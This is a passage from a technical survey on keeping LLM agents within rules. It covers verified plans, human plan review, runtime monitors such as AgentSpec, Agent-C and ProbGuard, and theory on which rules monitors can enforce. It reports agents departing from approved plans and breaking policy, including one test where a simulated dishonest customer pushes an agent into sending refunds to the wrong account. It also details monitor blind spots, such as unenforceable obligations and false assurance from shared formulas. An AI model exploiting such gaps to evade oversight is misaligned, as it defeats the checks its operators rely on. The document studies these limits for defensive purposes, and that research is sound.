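A proof about a plan applies only if the agent follows the plan, and a language-model agent can still deviate from a verified plan in its prompt.

### How often agents depart from their plans

The agents that Oota and colleagues tested often failed to carry out their own plans in order, especially longer ones. On household tasks, they followed plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, plans of six or seven steps in 5% to 21%, and longer plans almost never. The rate drops partly because a run counted only if it matched every step, and longer plans have more steps to miss.

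*TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) measured how often an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, made a different move from the one it had just planned. The agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, did so in 8.3% of steps, or 4.7% when the prompt contained a full plan. If these departures were independent, an agent with the lower rate would have a 38% chance of getting through 20 steps without one.

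A summary score can hide which steps an agent left out. Liu and colleagues scored coding agents with this formula:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that the agent performed, and order is the share that it performed in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. Suppose an agent finds the relevant code and patches it, but writes no test before or after. It has performed two of the four phases, in the right order, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63. This score looks like fair compliance even though the agent skipped both phases that would have checked its work.

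Some departures from the plan are sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. For each of the four models, there were also 4 to 16 bugs that it consistently fixed only without the plan. In these cases, the plan had usually led the agent to write a faulty test and then keep changing its patch to pass that test.

### Soteria's component test

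He et al. tested how much a verified plan helps when the agent can still depart from it. They ran Soteria on 50 airline tasks with two models, adding one component at a time. They counted a task as a success if the agent completed it without a violation.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
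| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan built from sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same, with a monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification removed only three violations for each model. The agent could depart from a sound plan, and Soteria sometimes had to continue with a plan that had not passed every check. Violations fell to zero only when a runtime monitor also checked each call before it ran. A working monitor should produce that result, because the researchers counted violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces.

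After that, the plan mainly gives the agent a route to follow when the monitor blocks a call. Soteria shows the agent its plan as a flowchart and removes branches as results rule them out. For example, if a booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch for bookings made within 24 hours disappears. If the booking is recent enough but the agent tries to cancel it before checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and identifies the missing check, and the flowchart shows the remaining steps. The agent can then run the check and request the cancellation again. If no branch of the plan fits, the agent has to work out what to do itself.

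A plan also helps enforce obligations, because a monitor can't block an omission. If an agent must read a file back after writing it, the monitor can't confirm that the agent failed to do so until the task ends, but the verifier can reject the plan in advance if any route to completion leaves out the read.

However, the component test doesn't show how much the plan contributes, because it never runs Soteria's monitor without a plan. The nearest comparison is AgentSpec, a separate tool that checks calls against rules. With GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec and Soteria both completed 60% of the airline tasks, though AgentSpec completed only 50% without a violation. He and colleagues also ran each method five times, giving Soteria three planning retries instead of eight. In those runs, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

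### Results with a stronger model

Soteria had a much larger advantage with Claude Opus 4.6. The baselines in this table are the agent without safeguards, AgentSpec, and two other tools that check calls without a plan.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | Retail | Files and other software tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed without safeguards, violations included | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Success, best baseline | 56.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
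| Success, Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Cost per task without safeguards | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task, Soteria | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |

The retail gain came largely from getting the agent to act. When a customer asked to exchange an item, the unguarded agent made 11 tool calls to identify the customer, the order and the product, then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected kind of change in 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them when it used Soteria. An unverified plan might have provided much of the same benefit, but the component test did not cover retail tasks or Opus 4.6.

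Soteria costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan after each message from the customer. The file and software tasks need only one plan, and that plan can save money by preventing wasted steps.

Opus 4.6 completed 8 of those 43 longer tasks with Soteria and 13 without it, but only 5 of the 13 were free of violations. Whether Soteria did better therefore depends on how much the rules matter. Some rules are precautions, such as listing a folder's contents before writing to it, and an agent that skips one may still produce the right file.

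### Advice, permitted paths and forced actions

Developers can bind an agent to its plan more or less tightly.

| Role of the plan | Calls the agent can make | Result of a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in the prompt | Any | The program executes the call |
| Advice, with a monitor | Any that break no rule | The program blocks only calls that break a rule |
| Only permitted path | Those the plan allows at this point | The program blocks the call and lists the permitted ones |
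| Only possible output | The next planned call | The model cannot produce a different call |

Soteria offers both of the middle options, and the results above come from the one with a monitor. He and colleagues illustrate the difference with a customer who wants to cancel reservation RES123 and also asks about RES456. When the plan reaches the cancellation, the agent first tries to look up RES456. The monitor allows this because a lookup breaks no rule. In strict mode, the program blocks it because the plan allows only the cancellation at that point.

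Strict mode has no monitor, so it accepts only fully verified plans. He and colleagues recommend it for high-stakes work where any departure from the plan is unacceptable, but it blocks harmless departures as well as dangerous ones.

TAPE is an example of the tightest binding. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes several plans, and the system merges them into a graph of possible routes.
2. A solver, which is a program for optimization problems, picks the best route that stays within limits such as a maximum number of actions.
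3. The system restricts the model's output so that it can produce only the next tool call on that route.
4. After each action, the system compares the actual state with the predicted one. If they differ, it starts again from step 1.

The third step reduced the rate of departures in Sokoban from 4.7% to zero. But an agent that follows a bad plan perfectly will still fail. For an agent that plans and acts one step at a time, Jeong and colleagues show that the chance of success is at most:

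[(1 − p)(1 − s·b) + p·s·r]^T

Here p is the chance that a planned action makes the goal unreachable, and s is the chance that the agent departs from its plan. The chance that a departure ruins a good step is b, and the chance that it rescues a bad one is r. T is the number of steps. For example, with p = 0.1, s = 0.08, b = 0.5, r = 0.2 and T = 20, the limit is about 6%. Preventing all departures raises it to only 12%, because one planned step in ten still makes the goal unreachable. If departures rescued bad steps more often than they ruined good ones, preventing them would lower the limit.

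The full TAPE system solved 46% of the Sokoban puzzles, while an agent with a plan in its prompt solved 17%. Without the forced output, TAPE solved 36%. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gain from forcing the output is uncertain, though the overall improvement is clear.

TAPE's solver enforces budgets but does not check norms, so a developer would have to add a verifier before the third step. The plan must also specify each call completely, because a step such as "choose a suitable flight" contains no definite call to force.

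### A plan made before the agent reads anything

An agent's course can also change because of what it reads. Emails, web pages and descriptions of third-party apps all become part of the model's input, and their authors may not have the user's interests in mind. Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describe a system that finishes planning before any such text can influence it. If a user asks it to email file.txt to John, it proceeds as follows:

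1. A planner writes an abstract plan using only the user's request. The plan refers to generic tools: a file reader fetches the text, and an email sender sends it to John's address.
2. A second planner matches each generic tool to an installed app, such as a disk app and an email app. It can't change the order of the steps or add new ones.
3. A program checks the completed plan against the user's rules on where information may go. If a step would pass private data to an app without the necessary clearance, the program rejects the plan.
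4. Another program runs the plan by fixed rules and keeps the apps apart. Each app receives only the data and abilities that the plan gives it.

The contents of file.txt therefore reach the email app as text to send and cannot cause another tool call. ACE withstood every attack in two standard security benchmarks and scored above 80% on a benchmark of ordinary tool use.

ACE's rules concern the flow of information, but a developer could test the same plan against other norms, because the whole plan exists before the first action. Fixing the plan in advance also makes ACE less flexible. It could not properly handle a request such as "do whatever my accountant's email asks", because the necessary steps depend on an email it has not yet read.

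### People who approve plans

Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and proposes a plan for the developer to approve or revise. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use such plans. Six described skimming them, limiting their reading time or approving them without scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Relying on a check of the result is reasonable for code that a developer can still discard, but it wouldn't work for a payment.

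People can easily trust a faulty plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, for six everyday tasks. One task required two currency transactions. The assistant could perform only one action per step, but its plan put both transactions in a single step, so it always missed one unless someone corrected the plan. Although a tutorial had explained the one-action rule, 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it to produce the right result.

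Two other tasks also began with flawed plans, and at least 79% of the people who could not edit those plans trusted them. Some of that trust was justified, because one of the plans led to the right result 78% of the time when the assistant ran it unattended. Across all six tasks, people's trust matched the researchers' rating of the plan only about half the time.

Letting people edit the plans helped little. The success rate on the currency task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people made the three good plans slightly worse on average. Letting people approve individual actions was more useful in a trip-planning task, where the plan was sound but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have found that error by reading the plan. Correct results rose from 3–6% to 22–23%.

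Explanations from the planner may help reviewers judge plans more accurately, as they did for participants in the exploratory study *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025). When the planner refined its plan, participants' trust tended to rise but their accuracy did not.

Felder and colleagues tried to improve reviews by changing the format of the plan. Their tool, Waypoint, lists the plan's assumptions with the evidence for each, highlights important decisions, and lets reviewers attach comments and tests to specific parts. Sixteen developers each planned one software feature with Waypoint and another in an ordinary plan mode. With Waypoint, they made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and 15 corrections to the software's behavior, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes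 in the ordinary mode.

The developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unattended, but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. The researchers planted no faults in the plans, so the study doesn't show whether Waypoint helps people catch faults.

Felder and colleagues then had agents implement all 32 approved plans without supervision, and checked whether they fulfilled the requests that reviewers had added. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the plans made in ordinary plan mode. The requests differed between the two groups, so this is only a rough comparison of the tools. Six of the seven failures in ordinary plan mode involved tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. In one of the two Waypoint failures, the agent set a list's sort order by a method that the approved plan had explicitly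 ruled out. Every implementation passed the researchers' tests of the requested feature, so those tests did not reveal any of these departures.

Even a careful reviewer can learn only a limited amount from a plan. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of plans for household tasks, and the ratings had a correlation of at most 0.18 with whether the agent succeeded.

### When the plan no longer fits

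A plan may stop working because the world differs from what the planner expected. Agents that Oota and colleagues' program held to a fixed plan completed every step in only 54% to 73% of household tasks before their budget ran out. When TAPE could not replan, its success rate in Sokoban fell from 46% to 38%.

But when the agent replans, the approval no longer holds, because the earlier proof or signature applied to the old plan. If the agent can revise its plan without another check, the approval constrains only the actions it takes before it first changes the plan.

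A program can repeat its check with fairly little computation, but it has to take earlier actions into account. Suppose an airline allows one compensation certificate per customer, and an agent issues one before its plan fails. A new plan that issues another certificate would seem to comply if the verifier considered only that plan. Soteria's published method starts each proof with an empty record of calls, so it could approve the second plan. The monitor could still block the second certificate, because it checks each call against the trace of the agent's earlier actions.

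Repeated approval is harder for people. In an interview with Felder and colleagues, one developer said that constant confirmations had taught them to keep pressing Enter. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence changes. A program could then check every revision and consult a person only under certain conditions, such as when the agent's plan now includes a new tool or more spending. Someone would have to define those conditions in advance, and a revision that mattered for another reason would go through without human review.

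Sometimes an agent is partway through a task when no acceptable plan remains. If a customer wants to change flights, an agent might cancel the old booking and then find that the new flight is full. Checking the plan again at that point can stop the agent from breaking a rule to get the customer a seat, but it can't restore the booking. Securing the new seat before canceling the old one could have avoided this, so it helps to check the order of a plan's irreversible steps as well as whether the plan follows the rules.

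## Checking actions one at a time when there is no plan

Many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one, so they have no plan to verify. Developers can still put a runtime monitor between the model and its tools to check each proposed call. Soteria pairs such a monitor with a verified plan, but several other systems use a monitor alone.

### Rules with a trigger, a check and a response

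*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing a monitor's rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The trigger is the event that makes the monitor consult the rule, such as an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. The check is a set of conditions, each a short program that returns true or false. If all are true, the monitor carries out the response.

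Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. One rule for such transfers is:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to transfer money |
| Check | The recipient is not a verified family member |
| Response | Ask the user to confirm |

The transfer to the son goes through without interruption. If the agent picks a new colleague who is also called Bob, the user can stop it.

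A response can also end the task, have the language model reconsider, or carry out an action that the rule's author chose in advance. The last option lets a rule add a step as well as block one. For instance, when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 meters away, one rule in a self-driving system sets the distances that the car must keep when following, yielding and overtaking.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three types of agent. One was a simulated household robot, which received hazardous instructions in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, it carried out between 0% and 79% of them, depending on the category, and with the rules it carried out none. A single rule, which stops the robot from pouring anything onto an object not on a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell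 from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules.

A coding agent given 750 risky requests tried to run 422 programs, and 333 of them (79%) triggered a rule. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the intended fault. The monitor referred the 333 programs to the researchers, who acted as the user and let 58 through as harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. In the driving tests, the rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios. Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the coding and household agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds.

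These rules dealt with hazards that the researchers already knew about. The researchers developed them on a tenth of the risky cases and tested them on the rest, which fell into the same categories. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, were less reliable. They caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, 96% of their alarms were correct, but they missed 29% of the hazards. One rule meant to prevent harmful pouring banned all pouring, including watering plants.

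AgentSpec has had mixed results with newer models. In tests by He and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's conformance on the airline tasks from 64% to 84%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 82% to 86%. On the 43 tasks with files and other software tools, Opus 4.6's conformance was 56% without AgentSpec and 47% with it, though this difference of four tasks may be due to chance.

### Testing the trace with a logic solver

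In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to data held in the tools, such as who placed an order. Their system, Agent-C, can look up such facts. Its rules specify which tool calls must come before or after others and how their inputs and results must match.

One rule for an online shop applies when the agent wants to see the details of an order. The agent must already have searched for the customer by email, the search must have found someone, and that person must own the order. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

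1. It looks up the facts that the rules need, such as the owner of the order.
2. It adds the proposed call to the trace so far and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
3. A solver, which is a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together, determines whether any continuation of this trace could satisfy every rule.
4. If one could, Agent-C allows the call. Otherwise it discards the call and has the model produce another.

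If the agent asks for an order's details before it has identified the customer, the solver rejects the call, because no later action can put the missing customer search earlier in the trace. But if a rule says the agent must close every file it opens, the solver allows it to open a file, because it could still close the file later.

Agent-C can look ahead to a limited extent because the solver considers continuations. If another rule prohibited closing a particular file, the solver would reject the call to open it, since no continuation could satisfy both rules. But the solver treats any later call as possible, so it wouldn't detect that the tool for closing files isn't working.

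Agent-C can also steer the model while it is still writing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surrounding program picks one. With an openly available model, Agent-C can return to the start of a rejected call and regenerate it, with a penalty on the choice that failed. Commercial providers don't reveal all these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C waits for the complete call and queries the model again if the call breaks a rule. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C inserts a harmless call that reports the error to the model at the next step.

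Steering is more efficient than starting again. With steering, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 40% less text on retail tasks and 54% less on airline tasks. It also completed slightly more tasks.

The tests used τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark behind He and colleagues' airline and retail tasks. In each task, another language model plays the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy, for instance by sending a refund to a different account. Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 did what the dishonest customer wanted in 5 of 17 retail cases without Agent-C and in none with it.

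As with Soteria's monitor, a working checker should produce perfect conformance. The checks take time, though. With the larger Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without safeguards.

### Warning before a violation is likely

A monitor that waits for a forbidden action may intervene too late. For example, a rule against collisions is little help once a car can no longer brake in time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates how likely a violation is and intervenes before it happens.

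One example in ProbGuard is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard describes the robot's situation with a few true-or-false conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then uses recorded runs to estimate how often each situation leads to each of the others. The robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, so the estimated probability of that change is 31/184, or about 17%.

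To avoid treating a possible change as impossible because it never occurred in the recorded runs, ProbGuard can adjust these estimates:

probability = (n + 1) / (N + k)

Here n is the number of times the change occurred, N is the number of times the robot was in the starting situation, and k is the number of situations that could come next.

A model checker uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the robot will never violate the rule from its current situation. If the chance is 86% and the developer has set a minimum of 90%, ProbGuard intervenes. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the prompt, which the agent can ignore. The warning includes the rule, the current situation and the reason for concern.

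With a household agent based on GPT-4o mini, warnings reduced unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Stopping the agent, the strictest option, reduced unsafe behavior by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, and it gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. When the minimum chance of remaining safe was set at 30%, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, three of them by less than a second. With a minimum of 70%, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead. A higher minimum gives earlier warnings, but it also makes the monitor more likely to interrupt a run that would have been fine.

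The accuracy of ProbGuard's estimates is limited by the recorded runs. The driving models used 30 runs per scenario, far fewer than needed to formally guarantee their accuracy. ProbGuard also doesn't update its estimates while the agent is in use, so they may become inaccurate if developers change the agent's model or prompt.

### Safety and liveness

Researchers in computer security had worked out what a monitor can enforce before language-model agents existed. They distinguish two types of property, or rule about a program's runs. In a safety property, every violation shows up in a finite trace:

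if a run violates the rule, some finite beginning of that run has no continuation that satisfies the rule

"Never delete a file in the log folder" is a safety property because once a deletion appears in the trace, no later action can undo the violation. A rule that an agent must never use blue folders is also a safety property, since a safety property doesn't have to prevent harm.

A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, without a deadline, so every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. For example, if a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, a trace with an unconfirmed payment is never a definite violation, however long it gets, because the confirmation may still come.

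Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a program run and intervenes at a violation can enforce only safety properties. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts this result to monitors that allow, block or replace an agent's tool calls but cannot undo them. Ray defines enforcing a rule as never letting a violation through and never altering a run that would have complied anyway. Ray proves that a monitor can do this only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor can store enough information to recognize which traces are still acceptable. To enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, for instance, it must keep a running total per recipient and day.

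If a rule is not a safety property, some run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still have led to one that complies. The monitor has to allow each step, since blocking it might stop a run that was going to comply, so it ends up allowing the whole violating run.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in 2005 that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold actions back and release them later. For example, it could hold a payment until the program sends the confirmation, then release both. Ray argues that this does not work for a monitor that must decide on each call immediately. Such a monitor can't take back a payment once it has gone out, and blocking the payment would disrupt a run in which the confirmation was about to follow. The ability to replace one call with another doesn't let the monitor enforce more rules.

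Holding calls back also works poorly for agents that choose each step based on the result of the last one. If the monitor delays the payment, the agent gets no receipt and may therefore never send the confirmation that the monitor is waiting for.

Prohibitions are safety properties, because a forbidden action or state appears in the trace as soon as it occurs. An obligation with a deadline is also a safety property, and a monitor can track it with a countdown. For example, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use a traffic rule that requires a car to start within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The monitor sets a counter to 100 and lowers it by one every tenth of a second. It clears the counter if the car moves and reports a violation if the counter reaches zero first.

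But the monitor can't prevent that violation by blocking an action, because the passage of time completes it. In 2013, Basin and colleagues distinguished actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, and the passage of time is in the second group. If the deadline is instead one of the agent's own actions, the monitor can block that action until the agent has done its duty, as a ticket gate does.

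| Norm | Type of property | What blocking calls can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete files in the log folder | Safety | Prevents every violation |
| Issue the refund before closing the case | Safety | Prevents every violation, by keeping the case open |
| Issue the refund within five days | Safety | Nothing; the monitor can only record the missed deadline |
| Issue the refund eventually | Liveness | Nothing; no finite trace is a definite violation |

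Keeping the case open does not issue the refund. If the agent never tries to close the case, the monitor has nothing to block and the customer gets no refund.

These results assume that the monitor can tell whether an action breaks the rule. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to people not on an approved list. A program can check the list, but recognizing personal information takes a judge that will sometimes be wrong. If developers make the judge stricter, it misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless emails.

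Even a perfect judge cannot enforce some rules. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies Schneider's limits to agents, and its results include rules about the purpose for which an agent uses information. A monitor has access only to the current run, but a violation of such a rule may be visible only in a comparison of several runs. For example, an insurer might forbid its agent to use a customer's diagnosis when setting a price. To test this, someone would have to run the agent again with a different diagnosis and see whether the price changed.

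### Reading a file back after writing it

Checking actions one at a time can fail to enforce He and colleagues' rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. Suppose the agent writes report.txt, sends a message to a colleague and then tells the user that it has finished, without reading the file back. The monitor allowed the write because the agent could still read the file afterwards, and it allowed the message because the message broke no rule. By the time the violation is certain, the agent has stopped requesting calls, so the monitor has nothing left to block. It could have prevented the violation only by blocking the write, which would have left no report.

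He et al. describe this limit in NeMo Guardrails, a tool that uses a second language model to check each call. The tool can block a write if the agent has not read the file first, but it cannot ensure that the agent reads the file afterwards.

Because an agent's task ends, a monitor can check the ending like any other event. When the model stops requesting calls, Agent-C checks whether the trace is allowed to end there. If a required call is missing, Agent-C ends the run with an error. The developer then knows about the omission, but the required call, such as reading a file, still hasn't been made.

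Developers could go further and reject the final message until the agent has read the file. Or they could write an AgentSpec rule that is triggered by the end of the task and reads the file itself, since the trace shows which file to read. But the rule is meant to make the agent notice a faulty write, so the program would also have to return the contents to the model and let it continue. Inserting an action is harder if the obligation involves a choice, such as finding a new flight for a stranded passenger. And if the agent has used up its budget or crashed, rejecting its final message has no effect.

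A plan check such as Soteria's avoids the problem because it makes the model add the missing read before the agent writes anything. Soteria also checks for unmet obligations at the end of the task, in case the agent didn't follow its plan.

### Blocked actions and completed tasks

Preventing violations is of limited use if the agent then fails to do its job. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both violations and task completion on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It compared three designs over 2,970 runs. In the simplest, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In the other two, the model wrote a brief strategy at each turn, proposed an action and then checked it in a separate role as verifier. The verifier had only general instructions in one of these designs, and also had the policy's rules in the other. After a rejection, the agent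 could try again, but the system accepted its last proposal after three rejections in a row.

The verifier stopped up to 94% of the proposals that broke the policy. Yet the safe success rate, which counts only tasks completed correctly and without a violation, stayed below 5% in most settings.

| Model and tasks | All completed tasks, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, general verifier | Safe success, verifier with rules |
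|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Safe success was just as low or lower without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause these low rates. The models completed fewer than a third of the tasks, even counting those completed with a violation, and nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's completed tasks involved a violation. The verifier's main drawback was that the designs that included it used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

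Sah and colleagues conclude that the verifier was good at recognizing violations but that the agents could rarely find a permitted way to continue. Their figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. Agents completed 18.7% of tasks in which the verifier rejected something and no other error occurred, and 21.3% of tasks with no rejections or errors. Most violations involved information the agent had made up instead of getting from the customer or the database. The verifier had instructions to approve one class of calls in which such information could appear, so it may have caught most of the violations it was looking for and missed the most common type. The rule about accepting the last proposal made little difference because it applied in only 28 runs.

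Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential empirical finding in their survey, but they give it their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study.

Kamath and colleagues obtained a very different result on the same benchmark. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an agent is following a policy. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the ordinary tasks:

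| Monitor | Retail: conformance | Retail: safe success | Airline: conformance | Airline: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The gains with stronger models were smaller. With Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5's safe success rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on airline tasks. GPT-5's rose from 71.0% to 73.6% on retail tasks and from 38.0% to 42.8% on airline tasks.

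Part of this rise may come from how the researchers scored the tasks. They counted a task completed with a violation as a failure. If a monitor blocks the violation and the agent then completes the task properly, safe success rises even though the agent has completed no more tasks than before. An agent that breaks many rules has more to gain this way, which would fit the larger improvement with Qwen3-32B.

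The type of monitor also seems to matter. On the retail tasks, DynaGuard more than doubled Qwen3-32B's conformance but reduced its safe success by more than half, while the two rule-based monitors raised both. The agent, tasks and simulated customer were the same, so this comparison is more informative than one between the two studies. A language model acting as judge can reject calls that the policy allows or give the agent a wrong reason for a rejection. Agent-C's rule about orders also checks the database to see whether the customer owns the order, which a judge that reads only text can't do.

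Most of Agent-C's improvement came without steering the model during generation. Qwen3-8B's safe success rate on retail tasks was 11.3% without safeguards, 36.5% when Agent-C queried the model again after each rejected call, and 42.1% when it steered the model.

The two studies also had different baselines. Without safeguards, Qwen3-8B completed 11.3% of the retail tasks without a violation, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B completed none. Kamath and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play the customer, whereas Sah and colleagues used a much smaller model, limited the conversations to 15 or 30 turns, and checked for violations with their own audit program. Any of these choices could have lowered their results. Nobody has yet run both monitors under the same conditions.

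Even a rule-based monitor can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When He and colleagues added AgentSpec to Opus 4.6, the model's safe success rate rose from 52% to 56% on airline tasks but fell from 46.5% to 37.7% on retail tasks. Ray explains that a monitor's accuracy on recorded calls can't predict such effects because blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next. Developers therefore have to test the agent with the monitor running.

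## Judging whether the constraint held

Suppose a developer cites "100% conformance" in a test as evidence that an agent's plans obey an airline's policy. Before the airline lets the agent change bookings, someone has to work out what that figure measures and whether the agent could have scored 100% while breaking the policy.

### Completion, conformance and safe success

Tests of constrained agents produce three main rates, each a share of all the tasks in the test:

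- Completion is the share of tasks that the agent completed, whether or not it broke a rule.
- Conformance is the share in which it broke no rule, whether or not it completed the task.
- The safe success rate is the share that it completed without breaking a rule.

He and colleagues report all three. Without safeguards, GPT-5.4-mini completed 48% of 50 airline tasks, conformed in 64% and completed 34% without a violation. These rates correspond to the following numbers of tasks:

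| | No violation | At least one violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Not completed | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| Total | 32 | 18 | 50 |

The completion rate includes the 7 tasks in which the agent broke a rule, and conformance includes the 15 tasks it left unfinished. An agent that made no tool calls would have perfect conformance in this test, because every formula restricts only the calls an agent makes.

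The safe success rate avoids both problems, but it does not distinguish among the other 33 tasks. In 15 of them a customer still needs help, while in 18 the agent broke a rule and may have done something hard to undo. Agents with the same safe success rate can differ greatly in how often they break rules. On 43 tasks with files and other software tools, GPT-5.4-mini completed five, one of them without a violation, whether it ran with no safeguards or with a monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts. But it broke rules in 25 tasks without the monitor and in 6 with it.

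Completion and conformance don't determine the safe success rate either. They only set limits on it:

completion + conformance − 100% ≤ safe success ≤ the smaller of completion and conformance

If the two rates are 48% and 64%, the safe success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 48% (6 to 24 tasks). Someone judging a claim therefore needs all three rates, or the four counts in the table.

Even these figures don't measure how serious the violations were. The agent committed 29 violations in its 18 nonconformant tasks, and skipping a lookup counts the same as canceling a trip the customer has already flown.

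### How the test measures completion

The airline tasks come from a benchmark called τ²-bench. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent completes an airline or retail task if it leaves the database in the right state and gives the customer the necessary information. *MUA-RL* (2025) says that the designers of the original benchmark wrote each task to have a single correct outcome under the policy.

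Task completion is therefore a partial test of compliance that doesn't depend on He and colleagues' formulas. If an agent pays a refund that the policy forbids, the final database is wrong and the agent fails the task. But if the agent skips a required check and the outcome happens to be correct, the benchmark won't detect the omission.

The completion rate is also imprecise because a language model plays the customer. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), GPT-4.1 played the customer, and reviewers found that it made mistakes in 47 of 100 airline conversations. In 13 of those, a mistake made the task impossible. He and colleagues instead had each agent's own model play its customer. These simulated customers may make mistakes at a different rate, and a gap in completion between two models may partly reflect their different customers.

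Scores also vary by chance between runs. When He and colleagues ran the unguarded GPT-5.4-mini five times, its safe success rate averaged 35.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points, or about three tasks. The 34% in the main test is therefore typical, but a difference of two or three tasks between methods in a single run is weak evidence that one is better.

### False assurance from shared formulas

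With Soteria, GPT-5.4-mini's conformance on the airline tasks rose from 64% to 100%. Soteria's monitor blocks calls that violate any of 24 formulas, and the researchers used the same 24 to count violations. The result confirms that the monitor works, which was not guaranteed, since AgentSpec reached only 84% with the same formulas translated into its own rule format. But Soteria would also have scored 100% if the formulas had misrepresented the airline's policy.

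Dantas and colleagues call this problem false assurance: a checker can correctly report that a plan satisfies a formula, and the plan can still be unsafe because the formula is wrong. The formulas that He and colleagues published contain several gaps of this kind:

| Policy | Formula | Violation that the formula misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a canceled flight and $50 for a delayed one | Either amount is acceptable | Paying three passengers $300 for a delay |
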